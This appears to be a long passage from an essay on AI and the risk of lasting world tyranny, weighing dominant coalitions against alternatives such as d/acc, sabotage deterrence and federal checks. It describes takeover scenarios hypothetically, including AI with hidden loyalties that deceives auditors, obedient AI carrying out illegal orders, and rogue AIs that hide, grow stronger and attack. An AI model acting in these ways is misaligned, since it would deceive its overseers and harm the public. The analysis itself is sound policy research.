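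In his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan thinks luck had a lot to do with why the great totalitarian states were short-lived. Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it. Caplan sees no serious opposition to Hitler at home, and thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals and been less aggressive abroad.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, but their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Caplan therefore sees succession as the main weakness of totalitarian rule. Freer countries made this weakness worse, because senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and some lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it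 then learns little from the rest of the world and may fall so far behind that others can overthrow it at little risk.

Caplan rejects economic failure as a cause. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He argues that poverty mattered mainly because officials could compare it with wealth elsewhere.

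Tyrants also fall when their own soldiers and officials stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners gave up within three days of taking power.

The forum post *Singleton* suggests that history offers some hope, because dictatorships are not very stable and governments seldom become much worse after the first few generations of leaders. The post treats this as a first impression, partly because nearly all the examples had rivals. Britain might not have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France across the Channel. Isolated societies, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, are a closer match for a world under one power. While Japan kept foreigners out, its rulers almost eliminated guns,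 and they rearmed only after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A coalition with no outsiders might be able to maintain both a ban on superintelligence and a bad government for a very long time.

### How AI could remove each cause

No rival could defeat a dominant coalition, and the coalition might reach that position without a war. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They expect industry to expand explosively afterwards, and count a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers.

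Suppose a coalition with half of world output grew by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grew by 3 per cent. The coalition would have 91 per cent of world output after ten years and 99 per cent after twenty. Other governments would depend on it for medicines, machines and defence, and could hardly refuse what it asked. It would in effect govern the world, even if it never invaded anyone and nobody had voted for a world government.

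This assumes that the technology does not spread. Caplan thought in 2008 that it would, because modern communications would stop any country from keeping a breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the rest. The progress of Chinese AI companies supports his view so far. But if AI sped up progress tenfold, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress.

Succession would matter less if a regime could preserve its founders' aims without relying on heirs. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how this could be done with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Later generations can dispute what a written constitution was intended to mean. With AGI, the founders could discuss their aims at length with an AI and store it, so that their successors could consult it about cases the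 founders never foresaw. If the regime kept copies in many places, some would survive any local disaster. By comparing the copies and correcting errors, it could preserve them unchanged for millions of years.

The regime would also need AI systems that went on pursuing those aims. They would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter what they wanted. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

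- The regime could regularly return each system to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned more.
- For important decisions, the regime could start up several fresh copies of the original mind and let them discuss the question.
- It could test a system's loyalty in simulated crises, and examine the computations behind its answers.

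If some argument kept changing the systems' aims, the regime could keep them from encountering it, or even halt all progress in philosophy and technology. A world government could sustain such a halt because, unlike a state with rivals, it would not risk being overtaken.

Such a regime would not need human soldiers who might change sides or workers who might strike. It could also watch people cheaply. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly as much computing as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so by 2032 the yearly cost might be anywhere from about $300 to $15,000.

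They doubt that a dominant regime would have to go so far. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling in space beyond its reach. People could then say almost anything about their rulers, because criticism could not remove those rulers from power. Such a regime would be far milder than Stalin's but might be harder to end.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such permanence is feasible, not that it is likely. They are more confident that a regime could store its AI systems' aims and defend itself than that it could keep those aims from drifting. The regime would also have to solve alignment, but an easier version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and no competitor would be rushing the work. Finnveden and colleagues also cite a calculation by Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks, that the average dictator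 would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. This counts against Caplan's emphasis on succession, because it suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging.

This analysis gives more reason to worry about an entente than about an enforced halt. The winner of a race would have the machines that Finnveden and colleagues describe. A coalition that kept its own ban would not have them, so its leaders would still grow old and would still need human inspectors and soldiers. The ban is incomplete protection, because AI that is well below human level in some areas might be enough to stabilise a regime, and a founder might secretly break the ban.

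### How likely a lasting tyranny is

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. In a post on Econlib (2008) he called a totalitarian world order "probably more likely than most people think". His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. He admits that these are guesses, and he made them long before today's AI existed.

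Under an entente or an enforced halt, the right figure lies somewhere between 0.1 per cent, Caplan's lowest, and 25 per cent, depending on how much independence countries keep. About 190 countries would remain, which seems to favour the low end, but in his argument a country protects the others only if it is free and can act for itself. If the coalition dealt only with AI, officials in an unfree country could still see how people lived in a free one, but no free country could threaten the coalition itself.

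The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also worries, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, that bodies monitoring and enforcing rules on dangerous technology would centralise power that totalitarians could then capture. It does not consider this particularly likely, because a regime that wanted to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad. Every past regime faced these obstacles, but AI might solve the technical problems and make resistance futile.

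### How a few people could capture a democracy's coalition

A coalition that began with elections and independent courts could still become a tyranny if a few people gained control of its AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make this easier.

AI systems that obey only the head of an institution could remove a check on tyranny. Even dictators have so far needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. Two senior officials left their posts rather than obey, and although a third carried out the order, the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency. AI systems built to obey the president would have carried out the order without causing such a scandal.

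The second danger is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the army or the government but actually serve the head of the company that built it. Auditors might miss this, especially if the company had better AI than they did. The third is exclusive access. If only a few people could use the most capable systems, they would have better strategic advice and more powerful cyberweapons than the courts, legislators and journalists who were supposed to restrain them.

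Coups have been rare in stable democracies, but one could happen without anyone having planned it from the start. Davidson and colleagues imagine a government that hurries to replace soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Officials train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle what the robots should do when the two conflict. Years later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

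The entente would create many of the conditions that help a small group seize power: a powerful rival, a reason for secrecy and a reason to hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might speed up events tenfold. At that pace, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and few parliaments could supervise a government that had to act so fast. If a small group seized power in the United States, as the leading country, it might gain control of the rest of the world too, so the freedom of people in countries such as Indonesia would depend on whether American institutions could prevent a takeover.

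Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI development in a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of a dominant coalition could claim that exception, since they believe uncontrolled competition will end in catastrophe. An enforced halt avoids the danger of centralised development while it lasts, but the danger would return if the halt gave way to the single monitored project that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

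The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, puts the chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at about 10 per cent. Someone could stage such a coup without a global coalition, so this figure doesn't measure how much risk a coalition would add. A halt that kept everyone from getting the AI needed for a coup would reduce the risk.

### Whether a long halt needs a world state

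Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) argues that an indefinite halt on AI would require or lead to a world government, which could become tyrannical. A halt gets harder to enforce as research makes AI cheaper to train. If the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year for ten years, and the price of computing fell only sixfold over the same period, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $280. Inspectors would then have to monitor hundreds of millions of people instead of a few hundred data centres.

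Supporters of a ban reply that it can be much narrower than this if it starts early and covers the research that makes training cheaper. If the ban held efficiency improvements to 10 per cent a year and kept the price of computing from falling, the same training run would still cost about $39 million after ten years, which few people could afford. Governments would have to watch chip factories, data centres and some researchers, but would not need to control taxes, schools or newspapers. Yudkowsky argues that the nuclear non-proliferation regime never needed a world dictatorship.

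This reply is good for a halt of ten or twenty years but weaker for a halt of a century, because scientists might discover cheaper methods while working on something else, and each discovery would give inspectors a reason to ask for more power. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest against a ban with no plan for ending it.

Caplan also thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert some terrible danger. He accepts that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he thinks history shows that people often call a problem intolerable when the cure is worse. Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while some that waged "total war" on it starved. His argument is a reason to demand good evidence of the danger from AI, but it does not show that the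 danger is small.

### Who would enforce the limits

The coalition's founders could promise to limit its power before it became dominant. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power are feasible only in advance. These agreements would be hard to enforce afterwards, since no outside government would be strong enough.

A mandate confined to AI would be hard to keep narrow, because the coalition would decide what counted as AI and could use its control as leverage in other fields. Caplan similarly predicts that a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Members' courts and parliaments could enforce the AI mandate's limits by refusing to carry out orders that went beyond them, but only if the coalition had no army or police of its own. The lack of an army is therefore a better safeguard than any wording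 in the treaty. A court in Jakarta could also rule that the coalition had exceeded its mandate, but nobody could make the coalition comply.

An expiry date has the same weakness. The law of March 1933 that let Hitler govern without parliament was due to lapse after four years. The Reichstag, by then full of his supporters, renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and in 1943 he extended it himself. An expiry date would be a stronger limit if the coalition's inspectors worked for the member governments, which could call them home when the mandate ran out. Legislatures could also fund the inspections one year at a time. But the coalition's leaders would probably control the intelligence about AI, and could always say that the danger had not passed. Sometimes they would be right, and letting the ban lapse could then be fatal.

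Dividing control among the members would be more dependable, at least between great powers. In an enforced halt, the United States and China could each resist a takeover by the other, but they would have much less reason to protect anyone else. If both became tyrannies, they might even keep each other in power. Caplan notes that the three totalitarian superstates in George Orwell's *1984* might be nearly as stable as a single one, because officials in each would see only the same misery abroad.

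The members of an entente would have unequal power. Australia could not stop the United States from taking over, so the smaller members would need to control something the United States needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the supply of chips across democratic countries. The Netherlands already has some leverage through its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan through its chip factories, but only until the United States could replace them. Inside each country, Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Legislatures and courts would have to enforce those rules while they still had the power to do so.

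AI systems built to refuse unlawful orders might keep enforcing a limit after everyone else had lost the power to do so. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the methods that could make a dictatorship permanent could also protect a constitution, while leaving voters free to change their government. Countries that disagreed could build AI together and give it the military power to enforce a compromise between them.

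But it is not always clear which orders are unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may disagree about the law, and a ruler who controls parliament can change the law before giving the order. Whoever trains the next generation of systems could also leave the rule out. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because leaders may not think of seizing power until they see a clear opportunity.

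The larger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to build a very capable AI that reliably obeys the law. If people knew how, much of the reason for a dominant coalition would disappear. An entente would have to rely on law-abiding AI as a safeguard before it could be sure that it worked, and an enforced halt would forbid the most capable systems that might provide that safeguard.

A promised right to leave protects a country only if it can survive leaving. The Soviet constitution of 1977 gave every republic the right to secede freely. But when Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Moscow cut off its oil, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed unarmed civilians in Vilnius. Lithuania managed to leave largely because the Soviet Union was falling apart. A world tyranny would have an even stronger reason to stop countries from leaving because, as Caplan argues, one free country could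 make all the others look bad.

The United States or China could leave an enforced ban on training dangerous AI systems and defend itself afterwards, but Indonesia could not unless one of them took its side. A full right of exit would also defeat the purpose of the ban. Indonesia might be allowed to leave the coalition's institutions but not the ban, and it would then lose whatever say it had.

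## Ways to avert catastrophe without a dominant power

A tyrant who captured a coalition powerful enough to enforce a ban in every country could use that power to control every country. People who fear this have looked for ways to avert AI catastrophe without a dominant power. Any such plan has to either stop the least careful developer in the world or ensure that everyone else can survive that developer's mistakes.

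### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of these premises is false. The paper describes two ways each premise could fail, which gives four survival stories. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted a fifth, with many AIs.

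| Story | What happens to the least careful developer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | It fails, because the science is too hard | AI can help to improve AI, and millions of human-level systems might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | A worldwide ban or taboo stops it | Everyone is tempted to carry on while others stop |
| Alignment | It succeeds, but its AI has no reason to destroy humanity | AIs and people compete for resources and control |
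| Oversight | People detect its dangerous AI and disable it | Safety measures must work almost perfectly for thousands of years |
| Many AIs | Well-aligned AIs hold its dangerous one in check | The dangerous AI may be stronger, or may need to succeed only once |

Cappelen and colleagues define survival in a way that includes some AI catastrophes. If AIs ruled the world permanently but left people free in their personal lives, humanity would survive by that definition, but it would have lost control of its future.

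Governments cannot choose a technical plateau, but they can ban research. Cappelen and colleagues see three ways to get a lasting ban. Argument might persuade people to support one, as it helped end chattel slavery. AIs might persuade them, perhaps because the AIs do not want more powerful successors. Or an accident might frighten people into a ban. A small accident is likely but would change few minds, while one that killed half of humanity would surely lead to a ban but is much less likely. People would also have to see that AI had caused the accident and that engineers could not easily fix the fault. AI agents plainly carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down but did not lead to a ban.

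Safety research could increase the risk of catastrophe by preventing smaller accidents that would prompt people to intervene. *AI Survival Stories* gives an example in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues want campaigners to be ready to use an accident or near miss to secure a ban, but they do not suggest that anyone should cause accidents.

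Two critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, thought that anger over lost jobs might bring about a ban sooner. Cappelen and colleagues replied that such anger has usually only delayed automation. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, though New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, is an exception. Even if European workers won a ban, the United States and China could carry on, and their economies would grow faster. A ban in one region therefore does not stop a careless developer in another, and a ban imposed on every region by force would be an enforced halt.

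A taboo on building superintelligence might need less force. Scientists nearly everywhere condemned editing the genes of human embryos to make babies, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. That taboo has held fairly well since, but a taboo on superintelligence would have to hold without exception if MIRI is right that the world could not survive a single breach.

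Alignment requires less than people often suppose, because an AI can be harmless without having good morals. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left for space, would be harmless. But building one harmless AI does not stop anyone from building a harmful one. Cappelen and colleagues expect that if AIs kept leaving the Earth, companies would build some that stayed and made money.

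Oversight has a similar problem, because each safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of disaster over 3,000 years would be 95 per cent. To keep the 3,000-year risk below 10 per cent, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 28,000. AI could improve oversight, but Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to sometimes outpace it, and developers to respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one.

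*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that most methods of checking an AI are useful only to someone who can stop. It borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is no more capable than its safety methods can handle. Tests can show that the AI is about to exceed that limit, but this helps little if competition forces the developer to continue. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it.

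Cappelen and colleagues treat their four original stories as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. The 6 per cent figure may be too low, because a careless developer that skimps on alignment will probably skimp on oversight as well. If oversight had only a 10 per cent chance of working after alignment had failed, and the other layers stayed at 50 per cent, the chance that all four fail would rise to about 11 per cent.

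With many AIs, humanity's survival would not depend on how careful one company was. Suppose any given superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of being aligned. If only one exists, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, about 70 per cent of them will be on humanity's side, and humanity will survive with about 70 per cent of the world's resources. Cappelen and colleagues present a model like this but do not rely on it. The AIs might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making an AI safe can limit its capabilities. Developers who use similar methods might also all fail to align their AIs.

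### One act or many

Yudkowsky thinks that only a pivotal act, in which one project stops all the others from causing catastrophe, would deal with the careless developer. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" he argued that no safe version of such an act exists, because no AI able to carry it out is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". An AI too weak to be dangerous cannot do much that people could not do already. Stopping other developers takes something far more powerful, because they do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the project that wants to stop them. A weak AI might teach the public to reason better about the danger, but another company could still destroy the world six months later.

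This argument is strong if the AI has to do the whole job, but less convincing if it only has to help. Inspectors already know how to check what a data centre is doing, but they may need too many people to check all of them. A fairly weak AI that made their work ten times cheaper could make a treaty practical without stopping anyone by itself.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that it is unsafe for a single project to force a change on the whole world, and concludes that no project should plan to do it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other companies will fear that the project might destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to finish first. The project will also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. The project's leader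 might then worry that one of them will leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

Critch proposes a pivotal process instead, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", which would make the internet much more secure and shut down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Imposing this system on everyone would be a pivotal act if one company did it, but if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part, the change would happen piece by piece and nobody would have to seize anything. Critch argues that this is safer and more practical than acting alone, though he admits that it would take an enormous amount of coordination and does not predict that it will succeed.

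Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the process sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the immune system, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter asked what an immune system based in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China. A third pointed out that any system clever enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for the AI to hack.

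The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows that a process of this kind can work. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone, companies developed substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. But the protocol worked partly because it could tolerate some cheating, since no single factory could destroy the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was releasing a banned gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions soon fell, and the ozone layer continued to recover.

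Critch's immune system would have to cover every country, because a single laboratory anywhere might destroy everything. If Indonesia refused to install its part, the other countries would have to give up on full protection or force Indonesia to comply. A pivotal process that allowed no exceptions would therefore have much the same power as a dominant coalition, though more institutions would share it.

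### What happens if obedient AI spreads

Even if every developer solved alignment, catastrophe might still follow. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that developers will probably build AI that follows its owner's orders, because this is easier than giving it good values and because people in charge like power. He argues that if progress is fairly gradual, no project will easily be able to stop the others, and most will not dare to try. AIs that can improve themselves will then, in his view, spread to more and more owners.

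Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma that many people play only once. An owner who orders an AI to hide, grow stronger and attack first will probably win. Decent owners will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the owner who attacks first is likely to be one of the worst. If one owner in a thousand would give the order, the chance that at least one would do so is about 1 per cent with nine owners and 63 per cent with a thousand.

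One commenter objected that if the first attacker wins so decisively, a pivotal act must be feasible, since the attack would itself stop everyone else. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that well-meaning people might put it off until someone worse had acted. This answer is reasonable, but it means his scenario depends on differences in ruthlessness as well as on technology.

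Herd considers several ways to avoid catastrophe. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived so far, so a handful of governments with superintelligence might survive for a while too. A loose group of AI owners might watch everyone else, perhaps with encryption that protects people's privacy. After discussing the problem with readers, he put most of his hope in the first people to control a superintelligence. He hopes they will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use their AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

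Herd's argument starts with the problem of many owners of superintelligence and leads to a dominant coalition. The coalition's members would already have the superintelligence they denied to others, so they would be more like the winner in an entente than like governments that had all agreed to do without it. Herd might avoid this conclusion if attackers had less of an advantage.

### Making defence stronger than attack

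Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to remove that advantage. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. Like Bostrom, he would speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But he particularly wants protection that does not require anyone to be in charge, because a central authority that decides who is dangerous can turn on the people it protects.

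He lists four kinds of defence:

- Sturdier physical infrastructure, so that people can live through a disaster.
- Protection against disease, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and early detection of outbreaks.
- More secure software and hardware.
- Tools that help people to judge which claims are true, without a censor to decide for them.

Buterin gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. He thinks this has helped it remain free and decentralised. Technology might give flatter countries some of the same protection. Buterin also ran nine polls on Twitter about monopolies over advanced AI. In every poll, most people preferred a ten-year delay to letting a single group control the technology, whether that group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not representative of humanity, but their answers suggest that philosophers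 are not the only people who want to avoid a single ruler.

Under d/acc, nothing stops the least careful developer from releasing a rogue AI. If a university in Bandung released one, the rest of the world would have to withstand it. This would be much easier if every computer were hard to break into, every laboratory refused to make a virus for the AI and every city were ready for an outbreak. Suppose that developers released ten rogue AIs over a few decades. If each had a 10 per cent chance of overcoming the world's defences, the chance of catastrophe would be 65 per cent. Defences that cut each AI's chance to 1 per cent would reduce the chance of catastrophe to just under 10 per cent.

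Somebody would have to pay for those defences in time, including in countries that cannot afford them. The defences would also have to keep up with increasingly capable AIs. Better locks and vaccines are useful against a human terrorist or a moderately capable AI, but a superintelligence might find an attack that nobody had prepared for. The case for d/acc is therefore much stronger if years of lesser dangers come first than if AI goes quickly from human level to far beyond it.

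In a second essay, in January 2025, Buterin acknowledged that d/acc might need to be supplemented by stronger measures if superintelligence could be only a few years away. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly permission. The permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off only one country's chips.

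This would remove one of the worst features of a dominant coalition, its founders' power to single out a country such as Indonesia or exempt themselves. But any one of the three bodies could still halt most large-scale AI in the world by refusing to sign. Someone would also have to make every chip manufacturer install the device and stop countries such as China from making chips without it. Buterin's defences do not lead towards a dominant coalition, but making his emergency brake universal would require something like one.

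### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Countries that cannot protect themselves against a rival's AI may try to prevent the rival from finishing it. Ordinary nuclear deterrence would come too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains the difference with a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the attacker's loss from the strike itself. Striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π, so waiting becomes the better choice as retaliation becomes more certain. With D at 100 and I at 1, victory must be worth more than 102 if π is 50 per cent, and more than 910 if π is 10 per cent.

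In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the loser cannot retaliate, because the leader either aligns its AGI and dominates everyone else in every field, or fails to align it and ruins both itself and the loser. A rival that wants to deter the leader must therefore threaten to act before the AGI exists.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI or lose control of it. The sabotage might include cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on the computers and power supplies needed for training, according to the summary in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Since every great power could expect the same treatment, none would make an open bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,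 or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage could remain stable only under demanding conditions. Governments would have to notice a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it. They would need to know which projects others would attack, so that nobody provoked an attack by accident or struck an ordinary data centre. And the country whose project was sabotaged would have to back down rather than escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments explain in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

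Critics doubt the first condition most. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than the scheme's designers admit. Satellites can detect a missile silo or a large data centre but not a better training method. If a government had a 70 per cent chance of noticing a project in time and a 70 per cent chance of then stopping it, the project would still have about an even chance of going ahead. A government that believed victory would give it permanent control of the world might take that gamble.

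MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the scheme with Yudkowsky's call for a ban that countries would enforce by airstrike if necessary. Both assume that outsiders can recognise some point on the way to superintelligence at which intervening would still prevent it. If progress speeds up sharply near the end, the warning might come too late. Governments could strike earlier to be safe, but then they would attack more projects that were harmless.

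A project's owner would also try to protect it. If better security made cyberattacks useless, rivals could threaten the project only with missiles, and a missile strike on American or Chinese soil could start a nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI may make such a war more likely in any case, by weakening nuclear deterrence. Governments could still build AI that weakened deterrence without breaking an agreement to stop short of superintelligence.

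Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On their view, capable states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves, and good rules could turn that temptation into a stable form of deterrence. This answers the objection that sabotage is dangerous, but not the objection that it might not work. Whatever their motives, governments would still need good information to make the threat of sabotage credible.

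A leader in AI might also be less threatening than advocates of a dominant coalition assume. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that there may be no single advance that brings a decisive advantage. For example, an AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose best AI was at level 15, but not one whose best was at level 29. Rivals can often stay close by stealing models, because AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would keep out a determined great power. If the gap stayed small, governments would have less reason to panic and attack. But each theft would put a dangerous model in the hands of another developer, possibly a less careful one.

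Deterrence by sabotage would be mutual only among great powers. China and the United States could threaten each other's projects, and either could destroy a laboratory in Indonesia, but Indonesia could not threaten theirs. If the arrangement lasted for decades, the great powers would probably have agreed on which projects to forbid, opened their data centres to inspectors and attacked anyone who broke the rule. The arrangement would then be very hard to distinguish from an enforced halt.

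### Restraint without a ruler

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, thinks that states can bind each other without creating a ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that people need protection from both anarchy, in which nothing restrains violence between groups, and hierarchy, in which nothing restrains the ruler. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which others check every power, including the central one. In his view, larger areas need such an order as weapons become more destructive, and nuclear weapons have made anarchy unsafe across the whole world.

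His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system. Its founders wanted to keep the states from fighting wars like those in Europe, but also feared a central government strong enough to crush the states. They divided its powers among several branches, kept its army small and left most armed men in state militias. When farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a federal tax on whiskey in 1794, President Washington had to raise about 13,000 militiamen from four states to march against them. The union could enforce its law only because enough states were willing to help.

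A similar arrangement for AI would prevent anyone, including the body that enforced the ban, from training a forbidden system alone. Several countries might each hold one of the permissions that a large data centre needed to run, and inspectors and troops would belong to the member countries. A careless company would face its own government first, and if that government protected it, the other members would act together. The chip industry already works a little like this, because no country can make the best chips alone. China and the United States are both trying to reduce that dependence.

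Deudney's design addresses Pettit's worry about domination more fully than the other plans do. Indonesia would belong to the union as an equal member, and the United States could not use the union's power without the consent of others. But the early American states had recently fought a war on the same side, shared a language and much of their law, and had an ocean between them and the strongest European powers. The United States and China have none of these advantages. A system with many checks is also slow. If the members took a month to agree that a project was dangerous, and the project took a week to finish, they would agree too late to stop it.

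The Philadelphian system did not last either. Its limits on federal power helped to protect slavery by keeping Congress from interfering with it inside the states. The southern states then tried to leave, and more than 600,000 people died in the war that followed. The union that emerged had a much stronger central government. If a large member tried to leave a union of states that had banned superintelligence, the union could face the same choice between letting it go and losing the ban, or fighting and risking becoming the ruler its founders wanted to avoid.

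Of these plans, Deudney's comes closest to matching the strength of a dominant coalition without giving anyone control of that strength. If every country joined, no member could defy the rest, and the union might count as a singleton in Bostrom's broadest sense. If some countries stayed out and the members enforced the ban on them anyway, the union would be dominant over those countries, no matter how carefully its members restrained each other.

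## How likely it is that an unforeseen process would suffice

Every known plan for averting AI catastrophe without a dominant coalition has a serious weakness. It doesn't follow that humanity's survival depends on a coalition, because this reasoning by elimination fails if a process nobody has thought of would also avert catastrophe.

According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, the philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the "catch-all hypothesis" to cover everything outside the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed so far. Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and the statistician G.A. Barnard had already said, in a debate published in 1962, that he thought nobody could ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Here, the catch-all is the hypothesis that a process nobody has listed will save humanity.

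### From a half to a quarter

Suppose a dominant coalition has a 10 per cent chance of saving the world, and all the other listed processes together also have 10 per cent. If nothing else could work, humanity has a 20 per cent chance of survival, and the coalition accounts for half of the futures in which people survive. If unlisted processes add another 20 per cent, the chance of survival rises to 40 per cent, and the coalition accounts for only a quarter of those futures.

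| Catch-all | Coalition's share of survival if other listed processes have 10% | Coalition's share if they have no chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 5% | 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 25% | 33% |

The last column is for someone who has rejected every listed alternative. With a catch-all of 1 per cent, she can still be fairly sure that if people survive, a coalition will have saved them, but with 20 per cent she should think it more likely that something else did. The argument by elimination therefore works only if the catch-all is small compared with the coalition's own chance, so it is weakest for people who give a coalition little chance. If they put that chance at 1 per cent, a catch-all of 1 per cent cuts the coalition's share of the total chance of survival to a half.

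### What people leave off a list

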